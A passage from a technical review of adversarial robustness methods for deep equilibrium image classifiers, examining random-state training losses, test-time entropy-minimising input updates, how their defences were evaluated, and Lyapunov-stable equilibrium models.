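The first term has the same state but different inputs, so it measures how much the perturbation adds to the gap. The second has the same input but different states, so it measures how much of the existing gap the cell passes on.

Suppose that the new contribution is at most 0.1 at every step and that the cell multiplies the distance between two states by at most 0.9. After t steps the gap is then at most

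0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵗ⁻¹) = 1 − 0.9ᵗ.

This is 0.10 after one step, 0.27 after three and 0.57 after eight, and it tends to 1. When x changes by 0.1, the one-number cell 0.9z + x reaches exactly these values. At the eighth step, 0.47 of the 0.57 comes from earlier steps.

Training could reduce either the new contribution or the state factor. Halving the new contribution to 0.05 or lowering the state factor to 0.8 would reduce the limit to 0.5. But after eight steps, the gap is 0.28 with the smaller contribution and 0.42 with the lower state factor, because a lower state factor takes several steps to have its full effect. In the slides for their conference talk, Yang, Li and colleagues present the random-state loss as the remedy for accumulation in the state. They address the input's contribution with a separate method that updates the image during inference.

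The bound describes plain iteration, while their models use Broyden's method, whose next state depends on several earlier ones. The bound explains how a small perturbation can build up along the path, but it doesn't prove that a loss on intermediate states will prevent this.

### The random-state loss

Write L(z, y) for the loss when the final layer classifies from state z and the correct label is y. With N solver iterations, ordinary PGD-AT uses the loss at the last state, L(z̃_N, y). The new objective replaces it with the mean over all states:

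minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(z̃ᵢ, y) ].

Computing all N losses would be slow, so training samples one of them:

1. Draw a step i between 1 and 8, each with equal probability.
2. Run the forward solver on the attacked image for i iterations.
3. Classify from the state it has reached and compute the loss there.
4. Use the gradient of this loss to strengthen the attack or to update the weights.

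A ResNet would be harder to train this way because its intermediate layers often produce outputs of a different shape and each would need its own classifier.

Memory use stays constant because the solver returns one state and doesn't have to store the others. Backpropagation needs only the five damped steps of the unrolled gradient. The exact gradient is unsuitable here because it assumes a fixed point, and an early state usually isn't one.

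Unrolling also affects which states the loss applies to. If training takes five damped steps from the chosen state, as the baseline does from the last state, the loss applies to the result of those steps, so even the earliest states are refined before they influence training. For the cell 0.9z + x, the first state is 10% of the way to the fixed point, and five damped steps with λ = 0.5 bring it to 30%.

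The objective maximizes the mean loss over all states with a single perturbation. Redrawing i at every PGD step would approximate this. Keeping i fixed throughout an attack would instead tailor the perturbation to that state, so training would average the maximum losses rather than maximize the average loss. This is a harder test for the model because an attacker who can adapt to each state does at least as much damage on average. The paper doesn't specify how often the training loop redraws i.

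Stopping at the randomly chosen state cuts the average number of forward iterations from 8 to 4.5, or by 44%. This speeds up training from 30.2 to 39.9 images per second with PGD-AT and from 24.0 to 30.6 with TRADES. PGD-AT therefore takes 24% less time per image, which suggests that the forward solver had taken up somewhat more than half of the training time. About 31 of the schedule's 210 passes through the data are normal training on a shallow weight-tied network. At the PGD-AT speeds, the remaining passes would take about 62 hours instead of 82 on the single graphics card that Yang, Li and colleagues used.

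### The baselines

The 2023 study uses a DEQ-Large with four image resolutions and sets the weight on the TRADES penalty to 6. All models classify from the second-to-last state. Each model's worst-case score is the lower of its accuracy under the strongest of the 144 PGD attacks and its accuracy under AutoAttack.

Yang, Li and colleagues list two baselines for PGD-AT. The first, from Yang, Pang and Liu, has 79.67% clean accuracy and 47.12% worst-case accuracy. According to the table's caption, every DEQ in the table uses an early-state readout, but these two figures come from the average readout in the 2022 study. The second baseline, a new implementation with a heavier Jacobian penalty, reached 77.89% clean and 47.58% worst-case accuracy. The second is the proper comparison for the random-state loss because both use the same readout, attacks and training settings.

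The TRADES baseline, which is also new, has 74.92% clean accuracy and 50.33% worst-case accuracy. Switching from PGD-AT to TRADES therefore raised worst-case accuracy by 2.75 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.97 points, before any change to the state the loss is applied to.

### Results of the random-state loss alone

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Ready-made PGD" uses the gradient at the last state, and "strongest PGD" is the lowest accuracy among the 144 attacks.

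| Training | State used for the loss | Clean | Ready-made PGD | Strongest PGD | AutoAttack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Equilibrium | 77.89 | 50.55 | 49.45 | 47.58 | 47.58 |
| PGD-AT | Random | 78.93 | 51.05 | 48.18 | 48.09 | 48.09 |
| TRADES | Equilibrium | 74.92 | 51.92 | 50.46 | 50.33 | 50.33 |
| TRADES | Random | 77.64 | 52.67 | 51.10 | 49.64 | 49.64 |

Worst-case accuracy rose by 0.51 points with PGD-AT but fell by 0.69 points with TRADES. Yang, Li and colleagues write that the random-state loss improves robustness over the ordinary baselines, but by their own worst-case measure this holds only with PGD-AT. The abstract's stronger claim of a substantial increase is based on results that include input updates. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* repeats the general claim in its survey of earlier work, without separating the two methods.

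Neither change is large enough to settle the question. The gain amounts to 51 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the loss to 69. On a test set of this size, the sampling error for a single accuracy near 50% is about 0.5 points. Separate training runs add variation, and the study reports no error bars. The direction of the effect also differs between the two strong attacks. With PGD-AT, the new loss lowered accuracy under the strongest PGD by 1.27 points but raised it under AutoAttack. The reverse happened with TRADES, where accuracy rose by 0.64 points under the strongest PGD but fell under AutoAttack.

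The method shows a gain both times only under ready-made PGD, of 0.50 and 0.75 points. This probably explains why it looked better during training. Yang, Li and colleagues find that the random-state loss always improves on its baseline in robust accuracy on held-out images throughout training, but they measured that accuracy with ready-made PGD-10 at the last state.

With PGD-AT, intermediate-state attacks lowered accuracy by 1.10 points more than ready-made PGD for the baseline, and by 2.87 points more for the model trained on random states. With TRADES, this gap barely changed, from 1.46 to 1.57 points. If supervising intermediate states protected a model from attacks through those states, the gap should have shrunk.

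Under perturbations designed for the TRADES baseline, the random-state model kept 60.00% accuracy, compared with 50.46% for the baseline itself. Attacks designed for the random-state model reduced its accuracy to 51.10%. The two models are vulnerable to different perturbations, so reusing the baseline's attacks would have greatly overstated the improvement.

Clean accuracy changed most clearly, rising by 1.04 points with PGD-AT and 2.72 with TRADES. The path-gap example may explain why. With a new contribution of 0.1 and a state factor of 0.9, the gap is 0.57 at the eighth state but averages 0.36 over all eight. Training on random states therefore uses states that are less distorted on average. This is similar to training against a milder attack, which usually reduces clean accuracy less.

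With TRADES, the new loss may only have moved the model along the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, although gaining 2.72 points of clean accuracy for a loss of 0.69 points of robust accuracy could still be worthwhile. One could test whether the random states themselves helped by lowering the baseline's TRADES weight until its clean accuracy also reached 77.64%, then comparing worst-case accuracy, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

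### Does a smaller gap make predictions safer?

Yang, Li and colleagues also measured the relative difference between clean and attacked states at each step. With TRADES, the clean and attacked paths were closer together in the model trained on random states than in the baseline. They offer this as an explanation for the method's better robustness.

The measurement supports the proposed explanation of how the loss affects the path, but the model trained on random states had lower worst-case accuracy than the baseline. The analysis used PGD-10, under which this model scored higher than the baseline. Under AutoAttack, which caused more errors in both models, it scored lower. Closer paths under one attack therefore did not guarantee better predictions under another.

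A small enough gap does protect a prediction. Suppose the final layer is linear. Let m be the amount by which the correct class outscores its nearest rival at the clean state, and let w be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. That rival can overtake the correct class only if the attack moves the state by at least m/‖w‖, the distance to the decision boundary, so a smaller gap is harmless in any direction.

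Comparing two models by their gaps alone ignores the distance to the decision boundary. A gap of 0.57 cannot change the prediction if the boundary is 0.7 away, but a gap of 0.36 can if the boundary is 0.3 away. Direction also matters, because even a large movement parallel to the boundary does not change the prediction.

Training can also reduce the relative gap by enlarging parts of the state that the classifier ignores. For example, if the sign of a state's first number decides the class, moving from (0.3, 0) to (−0.1, 0) changes the prediction, and the gap is 133% of the clean state's length. Moving from (0.3, 10) to (−0.1, 10) changes the prediction in the same way, but the relative gap is only 4%. A more informative plot would show each state's distance to the decision boundary for clean and attacked images.

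The random-state loss doesn't directly target the gap between clean and attacked paths. With PGD-AT, it rewards correct labels for attacked images at every step but never compares the two paths. TRADES does compare them, but by their predictions rather than their states. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that this resemblance to the path-gap bound makes TRADES the better partner for their methods. When the random-state loss was used alone, however, it was PGD-AT that gained in worst-case accuracy.

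### Other ways to supervise the path

An earlier method kept the equilibrium loss and added a second loss at a random state. Bai, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Equilibrium Optical Flow Estimation*, used DEQs to estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. Their total loss is

loss at z* + γ × loss at zᵢ, with γ below 1.

The second term, which they call a sparse fixed-point correction, is meant to keep the solver convergent, and they found that it worked better than Jacobian regularization on this task. Their method uses the equilibrium state in every update, whereas uniform sampling from eight states selects it only one time in eight. Yang, Li and colleagues don't report a version that keeps the equilibrium loss. It might protect the final prediction better, but the solver would again have to run all its iterations, and training would lose its speed advantage.

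In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) studied a different property, which they call path independence. A model is path independent if, for a given input, it settles into the same behaviour from every starting state. That behaviour can be a fixed point or a repeating cycle. For example, the update (z + 1)/2 is path independent because it always approaches 1, whereas the result of the update z + 1 depends on where it starts and how long it runs.

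The test for path independence solves for several inputs from zero, then solves for each input again, starting from another input's solution. The score is the average cosine similarity between the first and second solutions, so 1 means that they point in the same direction. Two training methods encouraged path independence: starting half of each batch from random noise, or running the solver for a random number of iterations. The second method is similar to the random-state loss, but uses ordinary inputs. Both methods improved accuracy when 12 networks were retrained to compute running parities of bit strings, including on strings of lengths outside the training set. A penalty that discouraged path independence reduced accuracy.

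Anil and colleagues ran an adversarial test that attacked the starting state instead of the input, with no limit on the size of the change. A path-dependent network for solving mazes fell from 87.12% accuracy to 0%, while a path-independent one stayed at 100%. In the DEQ classifiers discussed here, the starting state is always zero and the attacker can't change it. The closest Anil and colleagues came to perturbing inputs was training models on lightly blurred digits and testing them on heavily blurred ones.

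Path independence doesn't limit sensitivity to the input either. The cells 0.9z + x and 0.99z + x would both have a perfect score, although the fixed point of the second is ten times as sensitive to x.

*Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* supervises every state on a solver path to shorten the path. A student model learns from recorded paths, with an ordinary DEQ as its teacher, and is trained with three losses. A global loss pulls the student's prediction from any recorded state towards the end of the path. A local loss makes the student's predictions from neighbouring states agree, which keeps it stable over several steps. A task loss with a small weight rewards correct labels or words predicted from early states.

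In language modelling, the best combination of loss weights gave a perplexity of 25.0, compared with 25.5 without the task loss and with the other weights unchanged. On ImageNet, the student reached 47.12% accuracy after one evaluation of the network, compared with 1.17% for an ordinary DEQ, and 74.04% after eight, compared with 64.13%.

These experiments involve no attacks, and the losses compare states only for the same input. If a perturbed image leads the teacher to a wrong fixed point, a student that copies the teacher perfectly reaches the same wrong point sooner. One could distil an adversarially trained teacher, whose weights no longer change, but if the recorded paths came only from clean images, the losses would not require the student to match the teacher on attacked ones.

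| Method | What training constrains | Comparison of clean and attacked images | Test with attacks on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-state loss | Predictions for attacked images from any state | With TRADES only, through predictions | Yes |
| Sparse fixed-point correction | Outputs at the equilibrium state and one random state | No | No |
| Path-independence training | Results from random starts or after random numbers of iterations | No | No, only on the starting state |
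| Consistency DEQ | Agreement between a student's predictions and the end of the teacher's path | No | No |

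## Updating the input during inference to lower prediction entropy

The second method that Yang, Li and colleagues propose changes inference and, unlike the random-state loss, leaves training unchanged. While the solver runs, the method repeatedly adjusts the image within a small range to make the prediction from the current state more certain. A DEQ allows this because the image enters the cell at every iteration, whereas in a ResNet it enters only at the first layer.

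Combined with the random-state loss, the updates produced the study's highest worst-case accuracy, 51.50%, under TRADES training and its lowest, 43.79%, under PGD-AT. The gains are also uncertain because the study doesn't describe any attack that takes full account of the updates.

### The algorithm

The final layer turns a state z into a probability pⱼ for each class j. The prediction entropy of the state is

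H(z) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

Prediction entropy is zero when one class has probability 1. With ten classes, its maximum is log 10, or about 2.30, when all ten are equally likely. With two classes, probabilities of 90% and 10% give an entropy of 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69.

Yang, Li and colleagues start from a control problem: choose a change to the image at each solver step, within 8/255, so that the last state has the lowest possible entropy. Their algorithm approximates a solution by lowering the entropy of the current state at regular intervals:

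1. Start from the zero state and the received image.
2. Run two solver steps.
3. Hold the state z fixed and compute the gradient of H(f(z; x)) with respect to the image x. Move the image against this gradient, with a step size of 2/255, and keep the total change within the allowed range.
4. Repeat step 3 until the image has had ten updates.
5. Recompute the latest state with the updated image.
6. Return to step 2 until the solver has taken eight steps.

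Each image therefore goes through 40 updates in four groups. The number of updates per group is slightly unclear, because the experimental setup and the appendix give ten while another passage in the main text gives 20. The reported accuracies match ten, and using 20 would have changed the strongest model's accuracy under PGD by only 0.05 points.

The defender doesn't have the clean image, so the allowed range has to be centred on the received one. An attack and the updates together can therefore move a colour value by up to 16/255, but the updates can also undo the attack completely if they go in the right direction.

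The joint method of Gurumurthy and colleagues also changes the image while the solver runs, but it raises the loss to attack the model. Yang, Li and colleagues update the image and the state separately to avoid computing a joint Jacobian for them. Their entropy gradient passes through only one application of the cell. Like the unrolled gradient, it can therefore be much too small for the final state or can have the wrong sign.

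### Entropy of clean and attacked images

The method relies on the observation that adversarially trained DEQs usually make less certain predictions on attacked images than on clean ones. In the example that Yang, Li and colleagues plot, prediction entropy falls steadily for the clean image but stays high for the attacked one. They propose lowering the entropy to guide the attacked path towards the clean one.

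They checked the observation with 144 versions of PGD. On average, more than three quarters of clean images had lower entropy than their attacked versions. The lowest share for any combination of attack and model was 68.79%. Mean entropy was always higher for attacked images, but by no more than about 0.21.

In other classifiers, attacks can lower prediction entropy instead. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, found that attacked images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were often misclassified with low entropy, and that stronger attacks lowered it further. Their defence therefore raises entropy before lowering it.

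Both patterns are possible because entropy depends on an input's distance from the decision boundary, whichever side the input is on. With two classes whose probabilities depend on the difference between their scores, entropy is 0.37 when the correct class leads by 2. An attack that puts the wrong class ahead by 0.5 raises entropy to 0.66, while one that puts it ahead by 5 lowers entropy to 0.04. Adversarial training may explain why the DEQs showed the first pattern, since it makes large reversals harder. An attacker who knows about the defence could still look for confident errors.

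### The analogy with dynamical systems

Yang, Li and colleagues also motivate this approach with dynamical systems theory, where entropy measures how quickly paths become unpredictable as a map is applied repeatedly. Under certain conditions, this entropy equals the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, which are the average logarithmic rates at which nearby states move apart. Lower entropy of this kind means a more stable system, so they propose lowering the entropy of the predictions.

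A model can have high prediction entropy even when its dynamical entropy is zero. For example, the cell 0.5z + x halves the distance between any two states, so its Lyapunov exponent is log 0.5, or −0.69. Because the exponent isn't positive, the cell's dynamical entropy is zero. The same is true of every contraction, but the final layer can still assign any probabilities to the fixed point, including an even split. Lowering such a model's prediction entropy can't lower its dynamical entropy, which is already zero.

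Dynamical entropy can also be high while prediction entropy is low. For example, the map that doubles a number and drops its whole part separates nearby states and has a dynamical entropy of log 2. If a final layer applied to those states always gave one class a probability of 99%, the prediction entropy would be only 0.06.

Both formulas contain −Σ p log p, but in the dynamical formula p is the weight of a region of the state space under a measure that stays the same for the whole system, while in the prediction formula p is the classifier's output at one state and changes along the path. The theory is therefore an analogy and does not predict that the updates will stabilise the model.

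Lowering prediction entropy can make the fixed point more sensitive to small changes in the input. Suppose the cell is 0.5z + x, the sign of z decides the class, and the updates may change x by up to 0.2. Inputs of 0.01 and −0.01 have fixed points of 0.02 and −0.02, which are close together and give uncertain predictions. The updates move the inputs to 0.21 and −0.21, and the fixed points to 0.42 and −0.42. Both predictions become more certain, but the gap between the fixed points is now 21 times as large.

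### How the updates can lock in an error

The same cell shows why an update may fail to correct an attack. Suppose an attack changes the input from 0.1 to −0.1, which moves the fixed point from 0.2 to −0.2 and changes the class. The updates could restore the clean input exactly, but every state on the attacked path is negative, so each update lowers x until it reaches −0.3. This moves the fixed point to −0.6 and makes the wrong prediction more certain.

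With two classes, lowering entropy favours whichever class is ahead. With more classes, a small step that acted directly on the scores would change the score of class j in proportion to pⱼ(log pⱼ + H), which is largest for the leading class. Updates to an image can't adjust each score separately, so the leading class may change, but the updates generally favour it.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined a similar defence for explicit networks that adjusts each image to make the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts. They point out that this does not move the decision boundary, so any apparent gain must come from obfuscation. Its reported robust accuracy was 79.2%. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

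One advantage of the DEQ method over that defence is that it acts before the final prediction exists. If the states for an attacked input start in the correct class and later cross into the wrong one, updating the input at an early state can strengthen the correct class before the crossing. But if an early state is wrong and later iterations would have corrected it, the updates may preserve the mistake.

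The changes in clean accuracy fit this account. In models trained with the loss at the equilibrium state, the updates lowered clean accuracy by 0.38 points with PGD-AT and 1.12 points with TRADES. In models trained with the random-state loss, which rewards correct predictions from early states, the updates raised it by 1.70 and 1.25 points, respectively. Entropy also fell most at the third state, and it fell further in the TRADES model trained on random states than in the ordinary TRADES model.

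Yang, Li and colleagues don't compare the entropy updates with random changes of the same size. That comparison would show whether lowering the entropy matters, or whether any change to the image disrupts a finely tuned attack.

### Robustness with the updates

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the four models with updates. AutoAttack was the strongest attack on all four, so its column also gives their worst-case accuracy. The last two columns compare that accuracy with that of the same type of model without updates.

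| Training | Clean | Ready-made PGD | Strongest PGD | AutoAttack | Worst case without updates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 77.51 | 53.01 | 51.62 | 49.31 | 47.58 | +1.73 |
| PGD-AT, random-state loss | 80.63 | 54.91 | 49.22 | 43.79 | 48.09 | −4.30 |
| TRADES | 73.80 | 53.74 | 51.41 | 50.52 | 50.33 | +0.19 |
| TRADES, random-state loss | 78.89 | 56.09 | 55.18 | 51.50 | 49.64 | +1.86 |

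The gain with ordinary TRADES is 19 of 10,000 images, which is too small to mean much. The gains of 1.73 and 1.86 points are larger than the sampling error, though the study reports no repeated training runs. The full combination improves on the ordinary TRADES baseline by 1.17 points in worst-case accuracy and 3.97 points in clean accuracy.

The model that combines the updates with PGD-AT gives the clearest reason for caution. It has the highest clean accuracy of the four PGD-AT models and the highest accuracy under ready-made PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 11 points lower. Its worst-case accuracy is 4.30 points higher without the updates, so some images must fool it only because of the updates. Yang, Li and colleagues don't explain the drop.

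In all four cases, the updates helped less against AutoAttack than against PGD. For the strongest model, they raised accuracy by 4.08 points under the strongest PGD attack and by 1.86 points under AutoAttack. This would happen if part of the benefit came from making the attack's gradients less useful.

### What the updates cost

With the standard settings, updating the input slows inference from 94.9 to 11.7 images per second, so classifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes about 14 minutes instead of less than two. The next table gives the strongest model's accuracy under PGD, in per cent, followed by its speed in images per second. Without updates, its accuracy is 51.10%.

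| Solver steps between groups | 1 update | 5 updates | 10 updates | 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.67 / 32.1 | 54.96 / 11.8 | 55.07 / 8.6 | 55.03 / 6.5 |
| 2 | 54.15 / 42.6 | 55.05 / 20.5 | 55.18 / 11.7 | 55.23 / 7.5 |
| 4 | 53.39 / 48.6 | 54.80 / 29.9 | 54.85 / 18.6 | 54.85 / 12.8 |
| 8 | 52.85 / 49.6 | 52.80 / 33.1 | 52.83 / 26.6 | 52.81 / 17.6 |

Fewer updates achieve most of the gain in less time. A single update after every two solver steps achieves three quarters of it and runs 3.6 times as fast as ten updates. Five updates after every four steps achieve about 90% of it at 29.9 images per second. These accuracies don't include AutoAttack, a stronger test, under which the faster settings may perform differently.

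The bottom row is puzzling because accuracy is about 1.7 points higher than without updates, even though the updates should have no effect. This row has only one group of updates, after the eighth and last solver step. According to the appendix, the models classify from the second-to-last state, which the solver has already computed by then. Consistent with this, accuracy barely changes with the number of updates. Either this test used the last state after all, or something other than the updates accounts for part of the gain.

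### How the study tested its defence

Attacking a model that changes its input is difficult because the attacker's perturbation also changes the updates. A common tool, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence forwards but replaces the part that is hard to differentiate with a simpler function when computing gradients, often by assuming that the defence returns its input unchanged.

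Yang, Li and colleagues considered BPDA unnecessary because their updates take place within the DEQ's forward pass. They cite a comment by Croce, Gowal and colleagues about a different defence, which removes perturbations with a generative model. BPDA was unnecessary there because the true gradients were available. Croce, Gowal and colleagues then averaged those gradients over the defence's random noise and reduced its robust accuracy from a reported 69.71% to 33.7%.

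The comment is therefore a reason to differentiate through a defence rather than leave it out of the gradient. The intermediate-state attack, as Yang, Li and colleagues write it, unrolls only applications of the cell, and the formula doesn't include how the updates respond to a change in the image. If the implementation follows the formula, the attack treats the updates as constants, which is close to BPDA with an unchanged input.

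Yang, Li and colleagues also transferred attacks between models. With updates switched on, the TRADES and random-state model had 55.19% accuracy against attacks made on the version without updates and 55.18% against attacks made on the version with them, a difference of one image in 10,000. For ordinary TRADES, the figures were 51.58% and 51.41%. They present this as evidence that the strongest attack on each model is the one designed for it.

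A near tie is weak support for that conclusion. An attack that exploits a defence should do clearly better than one made without it, and Croce, Gowal and colleagues list this as a requirement for a credible test. They give the example of AID-purifier, which adjusts images until a second network considers them unperturbed. In its original evaluation, an adaptive attack was no more effective than transferred attacks. A better adaptive attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 43.8%, compared with 56.0% for transferred attacks and 49.3% for the classifier without the defence.

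Auto-PGD used the same intermediate-state gradients, so it has the same limitation. Square was much weaker than the gradient-based attacks, which suggests there is no severe gradient obfuscation. But the study gives no Square result for the same model without input updates, so it can't show whether the updates help against a gradient-free attack.

### The record of similar defences

Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine defences that optimise something during inference, and all nine were less robust than reported. Five of them used a classifier that was already robust, but none of the five improved on it and four made it worse.

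Two of the nine are theoretically similar to the DEQ method. One adds a neural ODE with stable equilibrium points to a robust classifier. Its reported accuracy of 57.76% fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the classifier alone. The other treats the layers of a network as a path and corrects its intermediate states by optimal control. Its reproduced accuracy of 34.5% fell to 5.6%, with a smaller perturbation range of 2/255.

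*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) introduced defensive entropy minimization (dent), an earlier method that reduces prediction entropy during inference. Dent adjusts some of the model's normalisation parameters and leaves the image unchanged. It appeared to improve adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points under AutoAttack. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) reduced the gain to less than three points with an attack that looks for images that fool a whole family of adapted models. Their first attack, which alternated between adapting the model and attacking the result, was weak because each new set of attacked images led to a different adapted model. An attack that treats the DEQ's updates as constants could fail in a similar way.

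*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) examined CLIPure, a defence that adjusts images by gradient descent before classification. Under the software's default setting, the attack's gradient ignored how those adjustments depend on the image. With the full gradient, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 91.1% to 0.0% for one version of CLIPure and from 88.0% to 0.0% for the other.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found smaller but still large differences for defences that remove perturbations with diffusion models. One defence's accuracy was 61.57% under an earlier attack and 42.75% under their full-gradient attack. Another's fell from 67.65% to 35.29%.

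When Wesego and Rooshenas attacked several defences of this kind through their complete optimisation loops, two kept more than 85% accuracy on 128 images. But other results give little reason to assume that an incomplete attack is an adequate test. For CLIP, a model that links images and text, *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that an earlier method of adjusting images during inference offers limited robustness under strong attacks, and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing defences degrade sharply as attacks strengthen.

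### The attack that would settle the matter

The missing test is a PGD attack that differentiates through the entire defended prediction: all eight solver steps, every image update and the state the model classifies from. One update, before projection, is x′ = x − βg(z, x), where g is the entropy gradient and β the step size. Its derivative with respect to the received image x₀ is

dx′/dx₀ = dx/dx₀ − β(∂g/∂x · dx/dx₀ + ∂g/∂z · dz/dx₀).

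Treating the update as a constant keeps only the first term. The other terms contain second derivatives of the entropy because g is itself a gradient. If the implementation used only the sign of g, these terms would be zero almost everywhere and the attack would need BPDA.

Memory limits don't have to prevent such an attack. Du and colleagues save the intermediate images during the forward pass, then recompute one step at a time during backpropagation. The same technique would work for the DEQ if it also saved the solver's states. Time is a greater obstacle, because at 11.7 images per second, the forward passes for 100 attack steps on 1,000 images would take about 2.4 hours, and the backward passes would add more.

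The evaluation should run the same attack on the same weights with the updates switched off, and run Square and RayS on both versions. The attack should also include a loss that favours confident errors, since the updates would tend to reinforce them. For the TRADES model trained on random states, the baseline is its 49.64% accuracy without updates. If the full attack reduced the model's accuracy with updates below that figure, the updates would make inference eight times slower and the model less robust.

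## Adding stability constraints to adversarial training

The random-state loss and the input updates both act on the states the solver passes through. Another approach is to constrain the model so that its fixed points have a provable property. The choice of property matters, because a proof that the solver converges, or that a disturbed state returns to its fixed point, does not limit what an attacker can achieve by changing the image.

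### What Lyapunov stability means for a DEQ

Chu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, treat a DEQ as a system that moves continuously through time. Its velocity at state z is

F(z) = f(z; x) − z,

which is zero at a fixed point. A fixed point z* is Lyapunov stable if every path that starts close enough to it stays close. Formally, for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a path starting within δ of z* always stays within ε of it. The fixed point is asymptotically stable if these paths also return to z*, and exponentially stable if their distance from z* shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential.

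A Lyapunov function V can prove stability without computing any paths. V is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path. If V also behaves roughly like the squared distance from the fixed point and falls at a rate of at least αV for some α > 0, the stability is exponential. For the cell 0.5z + x, whose fixed point is 2x, the function V = (z − 2x)² falls at a rate of exactly V.

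This kind of stability doesn't guarantee that a solver converges, because solvers take discrete steps. For example, the cell −2z + x has velocity −3z + x, which always points towards the fixed point x/3, but plain iteration overshoots that point by more at each step.

### How the stability module works

The model has four parts. A ResNet-20 reduces each CIFAR-10 image to 64 numbers, a DEQ computes a fixed point from them, a stability module changes the result, and a final layer classifies it. The module learns V together with the rest of the model and checks the condition

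∇V · F ≤ −αV,

where ∇V is the gradient of V. The amount by which a state violates the condition is φ = ∇V · F + αV. If φ is zero or less, the module leaves F alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition:

F̂ = F − φ∇V/‖∇V‖².

For example, let V = z² and α = 1, and suppose the velocity at z = 1 is 0.5, which moves z away from zero. Then φ = 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, and the corrected velocity is 0.5 − 2 × 2/4 = −0.5, which moves z back towards zero.

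These equations prove stability for the wrong point. Chu and colleagues define V as ‖z‖² plus a learned convex term that is zero at the origin, so V has its minimum at z = 0 for every image. But a classifier needs different fixed points for different images. If the corrected system ran until it converged, every image would reach the same state and the model could not distinguish them.

The published design avoids this by applying the module once, to the state that the solver returns. But the stability theorem concerns whole paths, so it then guarantees little about the output. At an exact fixed point, F is zero, so with V = ‖z‖² the module outputs −αz*/2, a rescaled copy of its input. The learned term makes the module a more flexible layer, which may improve robustness, but the theorem would not explain that improvement.

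A correct proof for z* would still leave the input unprotected. Chu and colleagues argue that the model resists an attack if the disturbance to z stays within the stable neighbourhood. An attack on the image, however, passes through the ResNet-20, which has no stability constraint, and then moves the fixed point itself. The earlier one-number result, δ/(1 − a), extends to a cell that multiplies differences between states by at most L, with L below 1, and differences between inputs by at most ℓ. A change of size δ in the DEQ's input moves its fixed point by at most

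ℓδ/(1 − L).

Lyapunov stability alone limits neither ℓ nor the ResNet-20's effect on δ.

### Why the model has an orthogonal layer

Stable fixed points for different classes may lie close together, which would leave each with only a small stable neighbourhood. Chu and colleagues therefore add a fully connected layer with an orthogonality constraint after the module to move the points apart.

An orthogonal matrix can't directly move states farther apart. It preserves the distances between them, and if it also reduces the number of dimensions, it can only bring them closer. It might help indirectly, because training can't raise the class scores by enlarging this layer's weights and so may have to separate the states earlier in the model.

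The experiments give mixed support. On MNIST, under PGD with a range of 8/255, the stability module alone lowered accuracy from 45.23% to 23.23%, and adding the orthogonal layer raised it to 50.35%. The same layer lowered the accuracy of an ordinary DEQ to 29.53%. On CIFAR-10, adding the layer to a model that already had the module lowered accuracy under PGD from 46.12% to 43.96%.

### Results with and without adversarial training

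Chu and colleagues used two l-infinity attacks with a step size of 1/255. Their PGD starts from a random point within the allowed range, while I-FGSM takes the same kind of steps from the clean image. The table lists CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, first under PGD and then under I-FGSM. The stable models include the orthogonal layer.

| Model and training | 2/255, 2 steps | 4/255, 5 steps | 6/255, 7 steps | 8/255, 10 steps |
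|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DEQ, normal | 33.37 / 34.25 | 22.87 / 23.00 | 16.81 / 16.65 | 11.12 / 12.36 |
| Stable DEQ, normal | 45.04 / 47.38 | 44.81 / 47.31 | 44.50 / 46.71 | 43.96 / 45.80 |
| Stable DEQ, PGD-AT | 60.43 / 60.46 | 60.42 / 60.34 | 60.41 / 60.18 | 60.23 / 60.08 |
| Stable DEQ, TRADES | 48.48 / 72.81 | 48.39 / 72.68 | 48.35 / 72.66 | 48.33 / 72.42 |

PGD-AT used seven attack steps during training and TRADES used ten, both with a perturbation range of about 8/255. Without adversarial training, clean accuracy was 87.71% for the ordinary DEQ and 87.87% for the stable one. The study doesn't report clean accuracy for the adversarially trained models or adversarially train the same DEQ without the module, so its results don't show what the module adds to adversarial training.

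There are several reasons not to accept the 60.08% figure, which would be well above the 51.50% worst-case accuracy of the best model in the 2023 study by Yang, Li and colleagues. Quadrupling the range should give an attacker much more power, but it lowered the PGD-AT model's accuracy under PGD by only 0.2 points. Chu and colleagues interpret this small drop as insensitivity to the size of the attack, but standard guidelines for testing defences treat it as a sign that the attack is failing.

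The attacks were also weak. They took ten steps of 1/255, so a colour value that starts 8/255 below its original can end at most 2/255 above it. A conventional ResNet-56, apparently without adversarial training, still had 36.58% accuracy under this PGD attack, whereas Yang, Pang and Liu reduced a normally trained DEQ to 0% with PGD-10 at the same perturbation range. The TRADES model's accuracy differs by 24 percentage points between two nearly identical attacks, which again suggests unreliable gradients.

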